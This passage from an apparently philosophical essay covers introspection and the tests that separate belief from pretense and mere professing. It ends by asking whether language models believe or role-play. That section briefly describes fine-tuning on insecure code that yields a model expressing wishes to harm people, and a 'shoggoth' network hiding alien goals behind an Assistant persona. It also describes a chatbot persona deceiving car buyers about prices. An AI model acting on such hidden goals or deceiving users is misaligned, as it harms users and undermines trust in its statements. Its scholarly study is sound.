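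The stocking study doesn't show that participants were wrong about which pair they thought was best. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they currently feel, and that they at least know their own evaluations and plans better than an observer does.

More recent evidence suggests that people also know quite a lot about how they choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the importance they had calculated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect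 match. With films instead of homes, it was 0.57. Many participants had an easy task because they had chosen by a single feature, but the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers excluded these people. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the features.

To test whether people were just inferring what had mattered to them from their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed those choices to other participants and paid them to work out the same thing. The people who had made the choices did better. (Researchers have made similar comparisons with language models.) This result counts against Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that an outsider could do as well, at least for choices where all the relevant features are visible. It counts less against Carruthers, because a person who had been thinking "too much traffic" as she chose would have had useful evidence that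 the observers lacked, even if she had to interpret it.

### Defending someone else's choice

In the stocking study, people at least knew what they had chosen. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), tested whether people would notice if their choice was switched. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times with each participant, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those they only later said they had suspected. In the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected.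 One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for real choices with those they gave for swapped ones and found very few differences. The man who cited earrings must have made up at least part of his explanation on the spot. If explanations of real choices look much the same, people may be making up some of those too.

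The experiment doesn't show that the participants had no preferences. They were choosing between strangers, nothing depended on their choice, and many may have liked both faces about equally. Some may have forgotten which one they picked, or assumed that the experimenter had remembered correctly. If people didn't notice that a stranger had replaced their spouse, that would be much better evidence that they don't know whom they find attractive.

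People can fail to notice even when their stated moral opinions are reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with 12 moral statements on a form attached to a clipboard. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off, exposing a version with two of them reversed. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor people's email now saw her rating next to a statement that it should be permitted to. The researchers then asked everyone to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and about half of all participants argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said on at least one issue.

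Carruthers can easily explain this. A rating in your own handwriting is good evidence that you hold a view, so you interpret yourself as holding it and say that you do. But Evans's procedure explains it too. A participant who reads that monitoring should be allowed may consider the question again, think of terrorist attacks that it might prevent, and conclude that it should. She would then be giving her honest opinion, even though she had only just formed it. Both explanations work best for people who could see some merit in either side. It would be more surprising if a lawyer who had spent ten years fighting government surveillance made the same mistake, and we can infer little about her from the average result.

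A later experiment suggests that the new opinions can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions in a similar way. The 140 participants corrected only half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their answers were still closer to the altered ones, especially if they had given arguments for them. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results. So asking someone to explain a belief can change what she says about it a week later. The researchers only compared answers, so they didn't test whether it also changes how she votes.

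### Insincere talk to oneself

The participants in these experiments were mostly trying to give honest answers. In *The social epistemology of introspection* (2022), Elmar Unnsteinsson argues that people can also mislead themselves the way they mislead others. He treats introspection as partly an act of telling oneself something. When Peg tells her friend Greg that she likes Bach, she is trying to get him to believe it, and when she says the same words silently to herself, she is trying to get herself to believe it.

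Unnsteinsson argues that introspection must include an act of this kind. If being in a mental state were enough to make a person believe that she was in it, that belief would be another mental state and would produce a further belief, and so on without end. Something has to select which states she forms beliefs about. He takes this to be an act of judgment, which people perform for reasons, as they do other acts.

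Those reasons need not include accuracy. Suppose that Peg doesn't like Bach but wants to join a prestigious Bach club in her neighbourhood. It will help to convince the members that she loves his music, which will be easier if she thinks so too. So she tells herself that she likes Bach for much the same reason that she tells Greg. She lacks the attitude she expresses in both cases, so Unnsteinsson counts both statements as insincere, although Peg isn't consciously lying to anyone.

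The argument about selection is the weakest part of this. Attention could select some mental states and ignore others automatically, just as a person notices her own name across a noisy room. Carruthers, whose work inspired much of Unnsteinsson's account, denies that people generally intend to communicate anything in inner speech. Whether or not he is right, a sentence can come into Peg's head because she would like it to be true.

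This makes sincerity harder to use as evidence. We usually call a statement sincere if the speaker would say the same thing to herself. Peg passes that test, and so does Alan if he tells himself every night that his papers are brilliant. The test rules out ordinary lying, but what people tell themselves may be no more reliable than what they tell others. Peg's record collection may be a better guide, and so may her reaction to the radio. If she turns it off whenever Bach comes on, without knowing who the composer is, she probably doesn't like his music.

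### What first-person authority covers

Much of first-person authority is compatible with these findings if it covers only what people now judge. When Juliet says all races are equally intelligent, she is giving the conclusion she has just reached, and her grading doesn't show that she reached a different one. The same goes for a shopper who says the last pair of stockings is the best, although she is wrong about why she thinks so.

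Carruthers would object that even here she is interpreting a sentence she heard in her head. Nichols and Stich, like the philosopher Alvin Goldman, hold that people sometimes know their thoughts directly and sometimes interpret themselves. Carruthers replies that they can't say when each happens, and that people make up explanations even for ordinary thoughts they should have been paying attention to. They can partly answer him by distinguishing judging from being disposed to act. Most of the clearest mistakes are about causes, past choices or future conduct, none of which a person can settle by considering whether P. If someone asks me whether the shop is open, and I look at the sign and say I think it is, I am very unlikely to be wrong about what I think, even if Carruthers is right about how I know.

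People are more likely to be wrong about their own beliefs when they want a particular answer. Peg and Alan may be wrong about what they judge at this moment, as well as about how they tend to behave. Gendler's account of vivid pretense would explain how Alan can be wrong, even if it applies to few people. So a statement of belief is better evidence of a person's present judgment when the person has nothing to gain from making it. People are most likely to have something to gain when they state the beliefs they are proudest of.

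Considering the arguments for a proposition doesn't reveal a person's standing dispositions. In the barracks, Kaipeng can say with some authority that he judges death not to be bad. But if he adds that he will be calm tomorrow, he is making a prediction, which he has to base on how he has behaved before. A soldier who stood next to him in the last battle can make the same prediction, perhaps more accurately, because Kaipeng's effort to be a Stoic may bias his own.

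## Tests that can tell belief from pretense and from mere professing

Every May, Nora returns to her home village for a festival at an old well. People there say the water cures back pain, and Nora tells visitors the same and drinks a cup with everyone else. She may believe it, or she may be pretending, as part of a game the village has played for generations. She may also be merely professing it, affirming it out of loyalty to the village without believing it.

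Asking Nora won't help much, and neither will watching her at the festival, because she would say and do much the same there in all three cases. An observer needs to find something that a believer would probably do and other people probably wouldn't. The accounts of belief, pretense and acceptance suggest six questions:

1. Does she treat the claim as true outside the setting where she usually makes it?
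2. Does she rely on it when a mistake would cost her a lot?
3. Can she drop it at will?
4. Does she draw conclusions from it without prompting?
5. Does she change her mind when the evidence changes?
6. Does it bother her to find that it conflicts with other things she thinks?

### Away from the festival

Suppose Nora hurts her back in February, at home, an hour's drive from the well. If she drives out alone to fetch water, she probably thinks it will help. Games, by contrast, usually stop when the players go home, and a lawyer can accept her client's innocence just for the trial. This test can miss a believer, who may not think of the well in February, like the driver who forgets that his bridge is closed. It can also mistake pretense for belief when the pretense isn't tied to a setting. Bob, the six-year-old who plays at being a troll, does it all day.

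Raising the stakes gives a pretender more reason to drop the pretense, but it also changes what a believer would do. If Nora needs an operation and chooses surgery over the water, she may still believe in the water, just not firmly enough to risk her spine. People can also act on a claim they don't believe if they are desperate. A man whose doctors can do nothing more for him may drink the water because it takes only an hour and might conceivably work. So the most informative tests use moderate stakes, high enough that a pretender wouldn't act on the claim but low enough that a fairly confident believer would.

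People can usually stop pretending when they want to, but they can't stop believing by deciding to. If a doctor asks Nora what she takes for her back, she may laugh and say the water is for the visitors. That would be good evidence that she doesn't believe in it. But an idea she can't drop isn't necessarily a belief. A visitor to the glass walkway can't drop her fear of falling, and if Gendler is right about self-deception, some people can't easily stop pretending because they don't realise they are doing it. The doctor also can't tell whether Nora has dropped the idea or only stopped talking about it.

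Conclusions that Nora draws for herself are harder to fake. One test is whether, on hearing that a new quarry may drain the well, she thinks of all the people whose backs will get worse or only of the festival. It matters that nobody prompts her, because people can work out what follows from a claim they don't believe. Helton describes a geometry student who supposes that a triangle has four sides in order to derive a contradiction. The student reasons from this supposition as carefully as from a belief, but she won't rely on it after class. A missing conclusion is weaker evidence, since people often fail to connect things they believe.

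### Whether she can change her mind

Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, but people often ignore evidence against what they believe. In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, Helton (2020) therefore requires only that believers be able to respond to it. If someone believes P and has strong evidence against P that nothing else cancels, she must be able to revise her attitude using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has, even if she isn't inclined to. Revising it means becoming less sure of P, suspending judgment or giving P up.

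One experiment that Helton cites shows the difference between being able to revise an opinion and being inclined to. Christina Schwind and colleagues asked people for their views on using medicines to improve the performance of healthy people, then had them choose one of eight short arguments to read. Most chose an argument for their own side, and their views hardly changed. When the researchers encouraged people to read an argument for the other side, their views became more moderate, so they had been able to revise them all along.

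An observer could show Nora a trial in which the well water did no better than tap water. If she becomes less confident and stops fetching it, she probably believed in it before. If she was only pretending, she had no confidence to lose and can go on with the game after reading the trial. A case in which nothing changes is harder to interpret. Helton compares the ability to revise a belief to the fragility of a glass, which is still there when the glass is wrapped in padding. Strong emotion or inattention can similarly hide the ability. A father who sees video of his daughter shoplifting may insist that she is innocent because he can't bear the alternative. He might accept the evidence if he cared less, and if so, his conviction can still be a belief. So a change of mind is good evidence that someone held a belief, but a refusal to change is only weak evidence that they didn't.

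The hardest case for Helton is her own example. A woman correctly learns that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain injury then leaves her unable to revise this one idea. The market moves to Sundays, her friends tell her so and she sees the notices, but she still turns up every Friday and tells anyone who asks that Friday is the day. She passes most of the other tests on the list. According to Helton, the woman's idea is no longer a belief and may be a pretense, an assumption or a delusion. Pretense is an odd description, since she can't stop and isn't playing.

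Helton's reason for excluding this case is an argument with two premises:

1. If someone believes P and has strong enough evidence against P, she is rationally obliged to revise that belief, unless a weightier obligation overrides this one.
2. Nobody is rationally obliged to revise a state that she is unable to revise.

It follows that a state nobody could revise in the face of such evidence isn't a belief. Van Leeuwen, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, agreed with much of the conclusion but not with the argument for it. He imagines a couple who maintain that their dog, Ireland, ought to come when they call her. If "ought" implies "can", they could conclude that Ireland is able to come. But they should first find out whether she can hear, and if she can't, they should give up the "ought". In the same way, we could say that the woman with the brain injury has a belief but is no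 longer obliged to revise it. This seems a more natural description of her than Helton's.

The test can still be useful even if it doesn't settle what to call her. Van Leeuwen describes two people who, in September 1977, both say that Elvis is alive. Sam missed the news of his death and plans to look up his concert dates. Terry heard the news, "rejected" it and built a shrine. A newspaper would change Sam's mind at once but not Terry's. Someone trying to predict what each will do next would need to know about this difference, whether or not Terry's attitude counts as a belief.

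### Whether the conflict bothers her

Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, accepts that beliefs can be badly supported, contradict one another and have little effect on what people do. She distinguishes beliefs by how people react when they notice such a failing: they feel uncomfortable and try to remove the conflict, or at least avoid thinking about it. David Lewis's beliefs about the streets of Princeton contradicted one another for as long as he didn't compare them, but it would have been very strange if he had noticed and not minded. People don't mind when imaginings from different episodes conflict, as when a child pretends to be an elephant in the morning and a pirate after lunch.

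Bergamaschi Ganapini applies this to Andrew, who tells people that if they clink glasses without looking each other in the eye, they will have seven years of bad sex. He has no idea how this could work and admits that it is false. The philosopher Andrew Huddleston, who came up with the example, calls the superstition a "naughty" belief. Bergamaschi Ganapini denies that it is a belief at all, because the conflict doesn't trouble Andrew and he feels little need to do anything about it.

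Nora might tell visitors that the water cures bad backs and then tell her own father to see a physiotherapist. If a friend points this out, she may get annoyed and say that the water only works on muscles, while her father has a damaged disc. Or she may grin and say "well, obviously". On Bergamaschi Ganapini's account, annoyance and an attempt to resolve the inconsistency suggest that she believes the claim, while the grin suggests that she was only professing it.

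But people have other reasons to dislike being caught in a contradiction. Bergamaschi Ganapini herself cites Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason largely to persuade others, and suggests that incoherence may therefore be unpleasant because it threatens a person's standing. If so, someone who only professes a creed will also be uncomfortable when a friend points out her inconsistency in front of the neighbours. Her reaction would be better evidence of what she believes if she noticed the conflict alone, for instance while filling in a medical form. Annoyance can also come from pretense if Gendler is right about people like the graduate student who threw her sherry.

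If Juliet notices that her grading conflicts with her arguments for equality, she may be ashamed and try to grade more fairly. Her shame would show that she cares about the conflict, but it wouldn't show whether the attitude behind her grading is a belief, since she could be just as ashamed of an alief.

### Excuses prepared in advance

Nora's explanation about muscles and discs might be an honest qualification she has always accepted, or an excuse she made up to protect the claim. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagines a man who says a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. A visitor sees nothing, and the man explains that the dragon is invisible. When the visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, the man says it floats. He also says that a heat sensor won't detect its fire, which is heatless, and that paint won't stick to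 it because it has no body. Sagan asks what the difference is between such a dragon and no dragon at all.

Sagan used the story to make a point about claims that no test could refute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, used it in a 2007 essay, "Belief in Belief", to make a point about the man's mind. The man has an excuse ready before anyone spreads the flour, so he must already expect the flour to show nothing. Somewhere in his mind, he has an accurate picture of what happens in an empty garage, and he expects to see the same things as someone who thinks there is no dragon.

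Yudkowsky took his title from Daniel Dennett, who used "belief in belief" for the conviction that it is good to believe something, whether or not one does. The man may think that decent people believe in the dragon, and may therefore tell himself that he does. Yudkowsky added another possibility in a second 2007 essay, "Professing and Cheering". He had heard a pagan woman on a discussion panel recount at length how the world began with a primordial cow. He decided that she was showing which side she was on, much as a football fan waves a banner, and wasn't trying to convince anyone, even herself.

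An excuse made in advance isn't always a sign of disbelief. Someone who tells a guest "you won't see our cat, she hides from strangers" expects the guest to find nothing, but he knows the cat is real. He also expects things that wouldn't happen in a house without a cat, such as an empty food bowl in the morning. So it helps to ask the man with the dragon what would be different if the garage were empty. If he can't name anything he expects to notice, the dragon makes no difference to his expectations. Even then, he might have learned the excuses from his parents along with the dragon and never worked out what the flour would show. And if people can hold contradictory beliefs, as some philosophers say Juliet does, he could expect an empty garage and still believe in the dragon.

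The timing of an excuse also matters. If Nora reads that the water failed in a trial and then thinks of a flaw in the trial, she may be defending a real belief. If she says beforehand that the water never works when scientists are watching, she already expects it to fail. It would help to have her write down her prediction before the trial.

### How much each observation is worth

None of these tests is decisive, so an observer has to combine them, for example with Bayes' theorem. The observer estimates how likely each observation would be if Nora believed in the water and if she were only pretending, then uses the ratio of the two to update the odds. Suppose the observer starts with no preference between the two explanations, so the odds are 1 to 1. All the numbers here are invented.

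| What Nora does | Likelihood if she believes | Likelihood if she pretends | Probability of belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the water works | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Also drinks it at the festival | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Then drives out for it in February | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Or, with a bad back, doesn't drive out for it | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.28 |

The first two observations multiply the odds by 0.95/0.90 and 0.90/0.80, bringing them to about 1.19 to 1, or a probability of 0.54. Her words and her conduct agree, but together they give the observer almost no evidence. The drive in February multiplies the odds by seven, which raises the probability to 0.89. If she stays at home instead, the odds fall by two-thirds and the probability drops to 0.28.

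In practice, people seem to give words much more weight than this. Bergamaschi Ganapini cites research by David Rose and colleagues in several cultures, which found that when a character in a story sincerely asserted something, people judged that he believed it and disregarded what he did. That is reasonable when pretense is unlikely, but less so at a festival, where pretense is more likely.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent once we know whether Nora is a believer or a pretender. Learning that she did one of these things must then not make the others more or less likely. Repeated statements break this assumption. If Nora says ten times that the water works and the observer counts each time separately, the probability of belief rises from 0.50 to 0.63. But a pretender who says it to one visitor will almost certainly say it to the next, so the other nine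 statements add very little evidence.

How much the February drive shows about Nora's belief also depends on her other traits and desires. If she is weak-willed and hates driving in the dark, she might make the trip only 20 per cent of the time even if she believed in the water. Staying at home would then lower the probability that she believes only from 0.54 to 0.51. Or she might want an excuse to visit an old friend in the village. If a pretender with that desire would make the trip half the time, the drive raises the probability only to 0.62. As with the woman and her umbrella, the same action can come from a different belief and a different desire. The observer can reduce this problem by choosing an action that Nora would have little other reason to take.

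The calculation also covers only belief and pretense. Nora might instead half believe in the water, or think it has a one in five chance of working. The 0.89 is the probability that she believes, given that she either believes or pretends, so an observer who takes other states seriously should be less than 89% confident that she believes.

### Paying partisans to be right

In surveys, Americans often give answers about plain facts that favour their own party. Supporters of the president's party, for example, tend to rate the economy as healthier than its opponents do. The two sides may really disagree about the facts, or some people may be cheering for their side, like the woman with the primordial cow. Researchers have tried to find out by paying people for correct answers, so that cheering can lose them money.

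Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, surveyed 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, when George W. Bush was president. They asked about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. A time limit made it hard to look up the answers. Among Democrats and Republicans who were offered no payment and saw no mention of Bush, 39.6 per cent of answers were wrong in the direction that suited the person's party, and 28.1 per cent were wrong in the other direction. The difference, a measure of partisan bias, was 11.5 points, and it fell to 6.1 points with payment.

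In the 2008 survey, the researchers gave another group no money but told them that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. Bias was 3.4 points with this request, 3.8 with payment and 9.9 with neither, so the money may not have mattered much. The request may have worked by making clear what kind of question people were answering, just as a serious question can get a child to admit that her telephone is a banana. Prior and colleagues suggest that many partisans treat factual questions as a chance to give an opinion unless prompted to do otherwise.

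They also found that the people who knew the most about politics were the most biased without encouragement, but that this was no longer true when they were encouraged. We would expect this if well-informed partisans knew some awkward facts and preferred not to report them.

But encouragement might also work by changing how people guess. A Democrat who has no idea what the unemployment rate is may reason that it must be high because a Republican is president. If she tries harder to be accurate, she may distrust this shortcut and give a lower figure. Her answer will then look less partisan, although she never had a belief about the rate. Prior and colleagues allow for this possibility, and some of their figures fit it. In 2008, the request for accuracy barely changed the share of correct answers, at 33.5 per cent compared with 33.2. Errors that suited the person's party became less common,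 and errors in the other direction more common. If people had been concealing what they knew, the share of correct answers should have risen. But chance could explain much of these small changes, and payment did raise the share of correct answers, from 32.3 to 36.5 per cent over the two surveys. Payment may therefore have brought out some knowledge as well as altering some guesses.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid people for correct answers and, to discourage guessing, also paid them for saying "don't know". If, to invent some figures, a correct answer earned a dollar and "don't know" earned 40 cents, someone who wanted the most money should answer only if she was at least 40 per cent sure. Small payments of both kinds sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, and people often recognised that they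 didn't know the answer. Some people who sound like committed partisans in ordinary surveys therefore have no settled belief about the fact in question. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019), Bullock and Lenz's review of this research, makes the related point that people construct many survey answers on the spot.

Some partisan disagreement about facts is sincere, rather than cheering or guesswork. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes a study in which people judged whether political statements were true and said how sure they were. Some of them could earn money for correct answers. Before each judgment, they chose one of five articles on the subject, from a left-leaning source, a right-leaning source, a specialist source or one of two mainstream ones. Democrats and Republicans differed substantially in what they took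 to be true. The choice of article helps distinguish belief from pretense, because a person who is paid to be right and still picks her own side's source probably trusts it. The answers she got from reading it would then be beliefs, even if they were wrong.

Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) used questions that left little room for guessing. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, when his press secretary was claiming a record audience, they showed Americans two unlabelled photographs of inauguration crowds. One was from Trump's inauguration and the other, visibly much fuller, was from Barack Obama's in 2009. They asked some people which photograph had more people in it. Most Trump voters answered correctly, but as a group they were much more likely than other people to pick the emptier photograph.

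Anyone looking at those two photographs would find it very hard to believe that the emptier one shows more people. The voters who chose it probably recognised the pictures and wanted to show support for Trump. A few may have sincerely believed something else, for instance that the photographer took the picture before most of the crowd arrived. They would have been answering a question about the inauguration rather than the photograph. Asking them to count the people in one small corner of each picture might have revealed the difference.

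## What belief and pretense could mean in a language model

Suppose a hotel near Nora's village puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it to speak as the spirit of the well. If a guest asks whether the water cures back pain, the chatbot will probably say yes enthusiastically. If she asks the same chatbot without those instructions, it will probably say there is no good evidence for the cure. It was hard to tell whether Nora believed in the water, but the chatbot raises a more basic problem, because it isn't clear what would be doing the believing or the pretending.

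A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The starting text is the *prompt*, which often includes instructions the user never sees. The network's *weights* are numbers that stay the same between conversations, while its *activations* are temporary numbers it computes as it processes a particular text. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network predicts an enormous collection of text well, most of it written by people. They then *fine-tune* it on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it replies helpfully. The character the chatbot speaks as is its *persona*.

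Some sceptics argue that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts words. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the training goal for a full description of what the trained network does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in many areas as a by-product. Tracking the truth may also help a network predict text.

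Networks can represent things that their training text never describes. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A separate program could work out from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But representing something isn't enough for believing it, a point Schwitzgebel made about the early stages of human vision.

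### Role-play with nobody behind it

We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he believed him to be Claudius, without attributing that belief to the actor. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose talking about chatbots the same way. They imagine a chatbot that is instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth and whose weights encode the true prices. Its sales talk would resemble a dishonest dealer's. On their view, the dealer is a character, and describing his beliefs and intentions doesn't commit us to saying that the network has any.

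Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with an actor fails in one respect. An actor has usually studied one part in advance, whereas a network keeps open a range of characters who could have produced the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the text grows. When the guest asks its age, the spirit of the well might say nine hundred years. If the guest has the program generate that reply again, the spirit might say it is older than the hills, because its age need not have been settled before the guest asked.

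The comparison with an actor may also fail in a more serious way. An actor has opinions of his own outside the play, but Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as role-play "all the way down". If they are right, there is pretense but nobody pretending, which is very unlike a child pretending that a banana is a phone. Berger and Dung (2026) warn in *Mask or Mind?* that "roleplay" in this debate is a technical term with little resemblance to what psychologists call pretend play. They also note that Shanahan has since allowed that attributing beliefs to some chatbots may be the best way to interpret them.

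In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that users are the ones engaged in make-believe. On this account, a chatbot's output means nothing literally, and users treat it as meaningful in something like a game. This fits a guest who chats with the spirit of the well for fun, but it is a poorer fit for a programmer who asks why her code crashes and acts on the answer, since she doesn't seem to be playing a game.

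### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop the idea of role-play into a theory of what training does. The three work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They argue that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting what someone will write next requires a model of what that person knows and wants. In their view, fine-tuning then selects and refines one of these characters, a helpful one called the Assistant.

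Their best evidence comes from training with surprisingly wide effects. Fine-tuning a network to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests can make it express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. This doesn't happen if the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is the same. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is only doing what they were asked. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in a school play.

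They leave open what else there may be besides the Assistant. On what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. On the shoggoth view, the opposite extreme, which is named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Another possibility is a human-like character who plays the Assistant. If there were such an actor or monster, a chatbot could pretend in something like the human sense, because the actor's or monster's beliefs could differ from the Assistant's. On the operating system view, only a character could pretend.

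An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. The prompt was a message from a user, who offered a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a repugnant one if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete it rather than reply as the Assistant. In one version, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the same network was about equally likely to produce either word in most versions. The network itself may have acquired a preference, or the Assistant's preferences may have affected what the network wrote for another character. Marks and colleagues don't think that results like this settle which explanation is right.

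On one view, it is sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a novel. But a reader who says that Anna Karenina believes something only means that she believes it in the novel. The analogy therefore justifies using "believes" to predict what the chatbot will do, but it doesn't justify concluding that anything actually has the belief. Unlike Anna Karenina, though, the Assistant can answer new questions and change files on a real computer.

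### Playing a character and realizing one

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls chatbots quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a *quasi-belief* if we can usefully interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it has a belief in any fuller sense. Berger and Dung report that he also distinguishes playing a character from *realizing* one, which means having the character's mental states. He connects the difference to how stable the character is. If a chatbot always did what the Assistant character would do, saying that it was only playing the character would no longer help predict or explain its behaviour, so it would have the Assistant's quasi-beliefs.

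Bob, the boy who plays a troll all day, shows why "always" matters. He would presumably stop if his mother seriously asked him whether he was a troll. A chatbot that kept to the Assistant under that kind of pressure would differ from Bob, but current chatbots seem to fall short of this. Berger and Dung cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found that the internal signs of the Assistant persist while a model helps with coding or writing but tend to fade in philosophical or emotional conversations. Nobody has said how much drift is compatible with realizing a character. Someone who thinks belief depends on internal mechanisms can also say that two systems with identical behaviour differ in what they believe.

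Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute. Even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether language models have actual beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to postpone that decision. The ELIZA example is weaker than it looks, because attributing curiosity to the program lets us predict that it will ask another question, but not that it will use the answer.

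### The network, the conversation or the persona

If the chatbot has quasi-beliefs, Chalmers attributes them to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. The hotel guest's two answers come from different conversations, so on this view no single believer has contradicted itself. But the view also makes the beliefs oddly short-lived and numerous. Millions of conversations may draw on the same stored information that Paris is in France, and each would have its own quasi-believer.

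Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations mainly in a network's activations, while the weights encode what the network has learned. The weights could hold something like Price's standing belief about when Rome was founded, and the activations could be something like the occasions when he thought of it. So it's reasonable to attribute general knowledge to the network, and to attribute to the conversation whatever depends on what someone has typed.

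It is harder to classify a persona as belief or pretense. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, suggest that a persona is a selection of the model's beliefs that a given context makes more prominent. Two chatbots could play the same helpful Assistant but give different advice about an unfair friend because one treats people as basically selfish. The researchers gave eight models two questionnaires, with and without a sentence such as "You are a philosopher." These sentences hardly changed the models' ratings of how good, safe, enticing or alive the world is. They had more effect on answers to a broader survey about morality, society and reality, and the largest changes came when the sentence described an accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

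One could attribute answers that stay the same across roles to the network, and answers that change to the persona. An unchanged answer is better evidence of a belief in the network if the new role clearly called for a different one. Otherwise, the answer may have stayed the same only because the role gave no reason to change it. For example, nobody has a firm idea of whether tax accountants think the world is alive.

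I doubt that the question of which candidate is the believer needs a single answer, but the choice matters when words and conduct conflict. If one persona affirms something and the network then acts against it under another persona, nothing has acted against its own professed belief. A case is discordant only if the words and the conduct come from the same candidate believer.

### Believing whatever best explains the behaviour

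Interpretationists can attribute beliefs to a language model without looking inside the network. According to Berger and Dung, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that the right theory of what a chatbot believes and wants is the one that best combines accuracy, precision and tractability. A complete calculation from the weights would be accurate and precise, but nobody could use it to make sense of a conversation. The description "it wants to be useful" is easy to use but imprecise.

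On this view, two theories could explain how the chatbot behaves as the spirit of the well. It may believe that the water works, or it may believe that the water does nothing and want to follow the hotel's instructions. Both theories predict the enthusiastic yes. They make different predictions if a guest mentions that she is cancelling spinal surgery to come and drink the water, because a chatbot that was playing along and also wanted to protect users should drop the act. An interpretationist would attribute whichever belief predicts more of these reactions.

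Interpretationism works only if a model's behaviour is steady enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein find that models' behaviour in games suggests planning that beliefs and desires would explain, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. Interpretationism may also help explain how models use words to refer to things. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even a model's new sentences could inherit their meaning from human texts, much as a photocopy inherits its meaning from the original. Inheritance less easily explains how a model could use a new name to refer to something. An interpretationist can credit the model with an intention to refer, if that explains its behaviour well.

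### Four criteria for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside. A model can't receive money for a correct answer, as the partisans in the surveys could, and there is no reason to think it would care. But researchers can read every activation, change it and see what happens to the output. They can train a *probe*, a separate classifier that tries to tell from the activations alone whether the network is treating a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like:

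1. *Accuracy.* It should mostly mark true statements as true and false ones as false, at least on subjects where the network has had a chance to learn the facts.
2. *Coherence.* The marks should fit together. If the network marks "the shop is open" as true, it should mark "the shop is closed" as false.
3. *Uniformity.* The network should mark truth in the same way across subjects. A pattern that works for capital cities and fails for chemistry may be tracking something about cities.
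4. *Use.* The network should rely on the marks in producing its output, so that changing them changes what it writes. A probe can pick up information that sits in the activations without doing anything.

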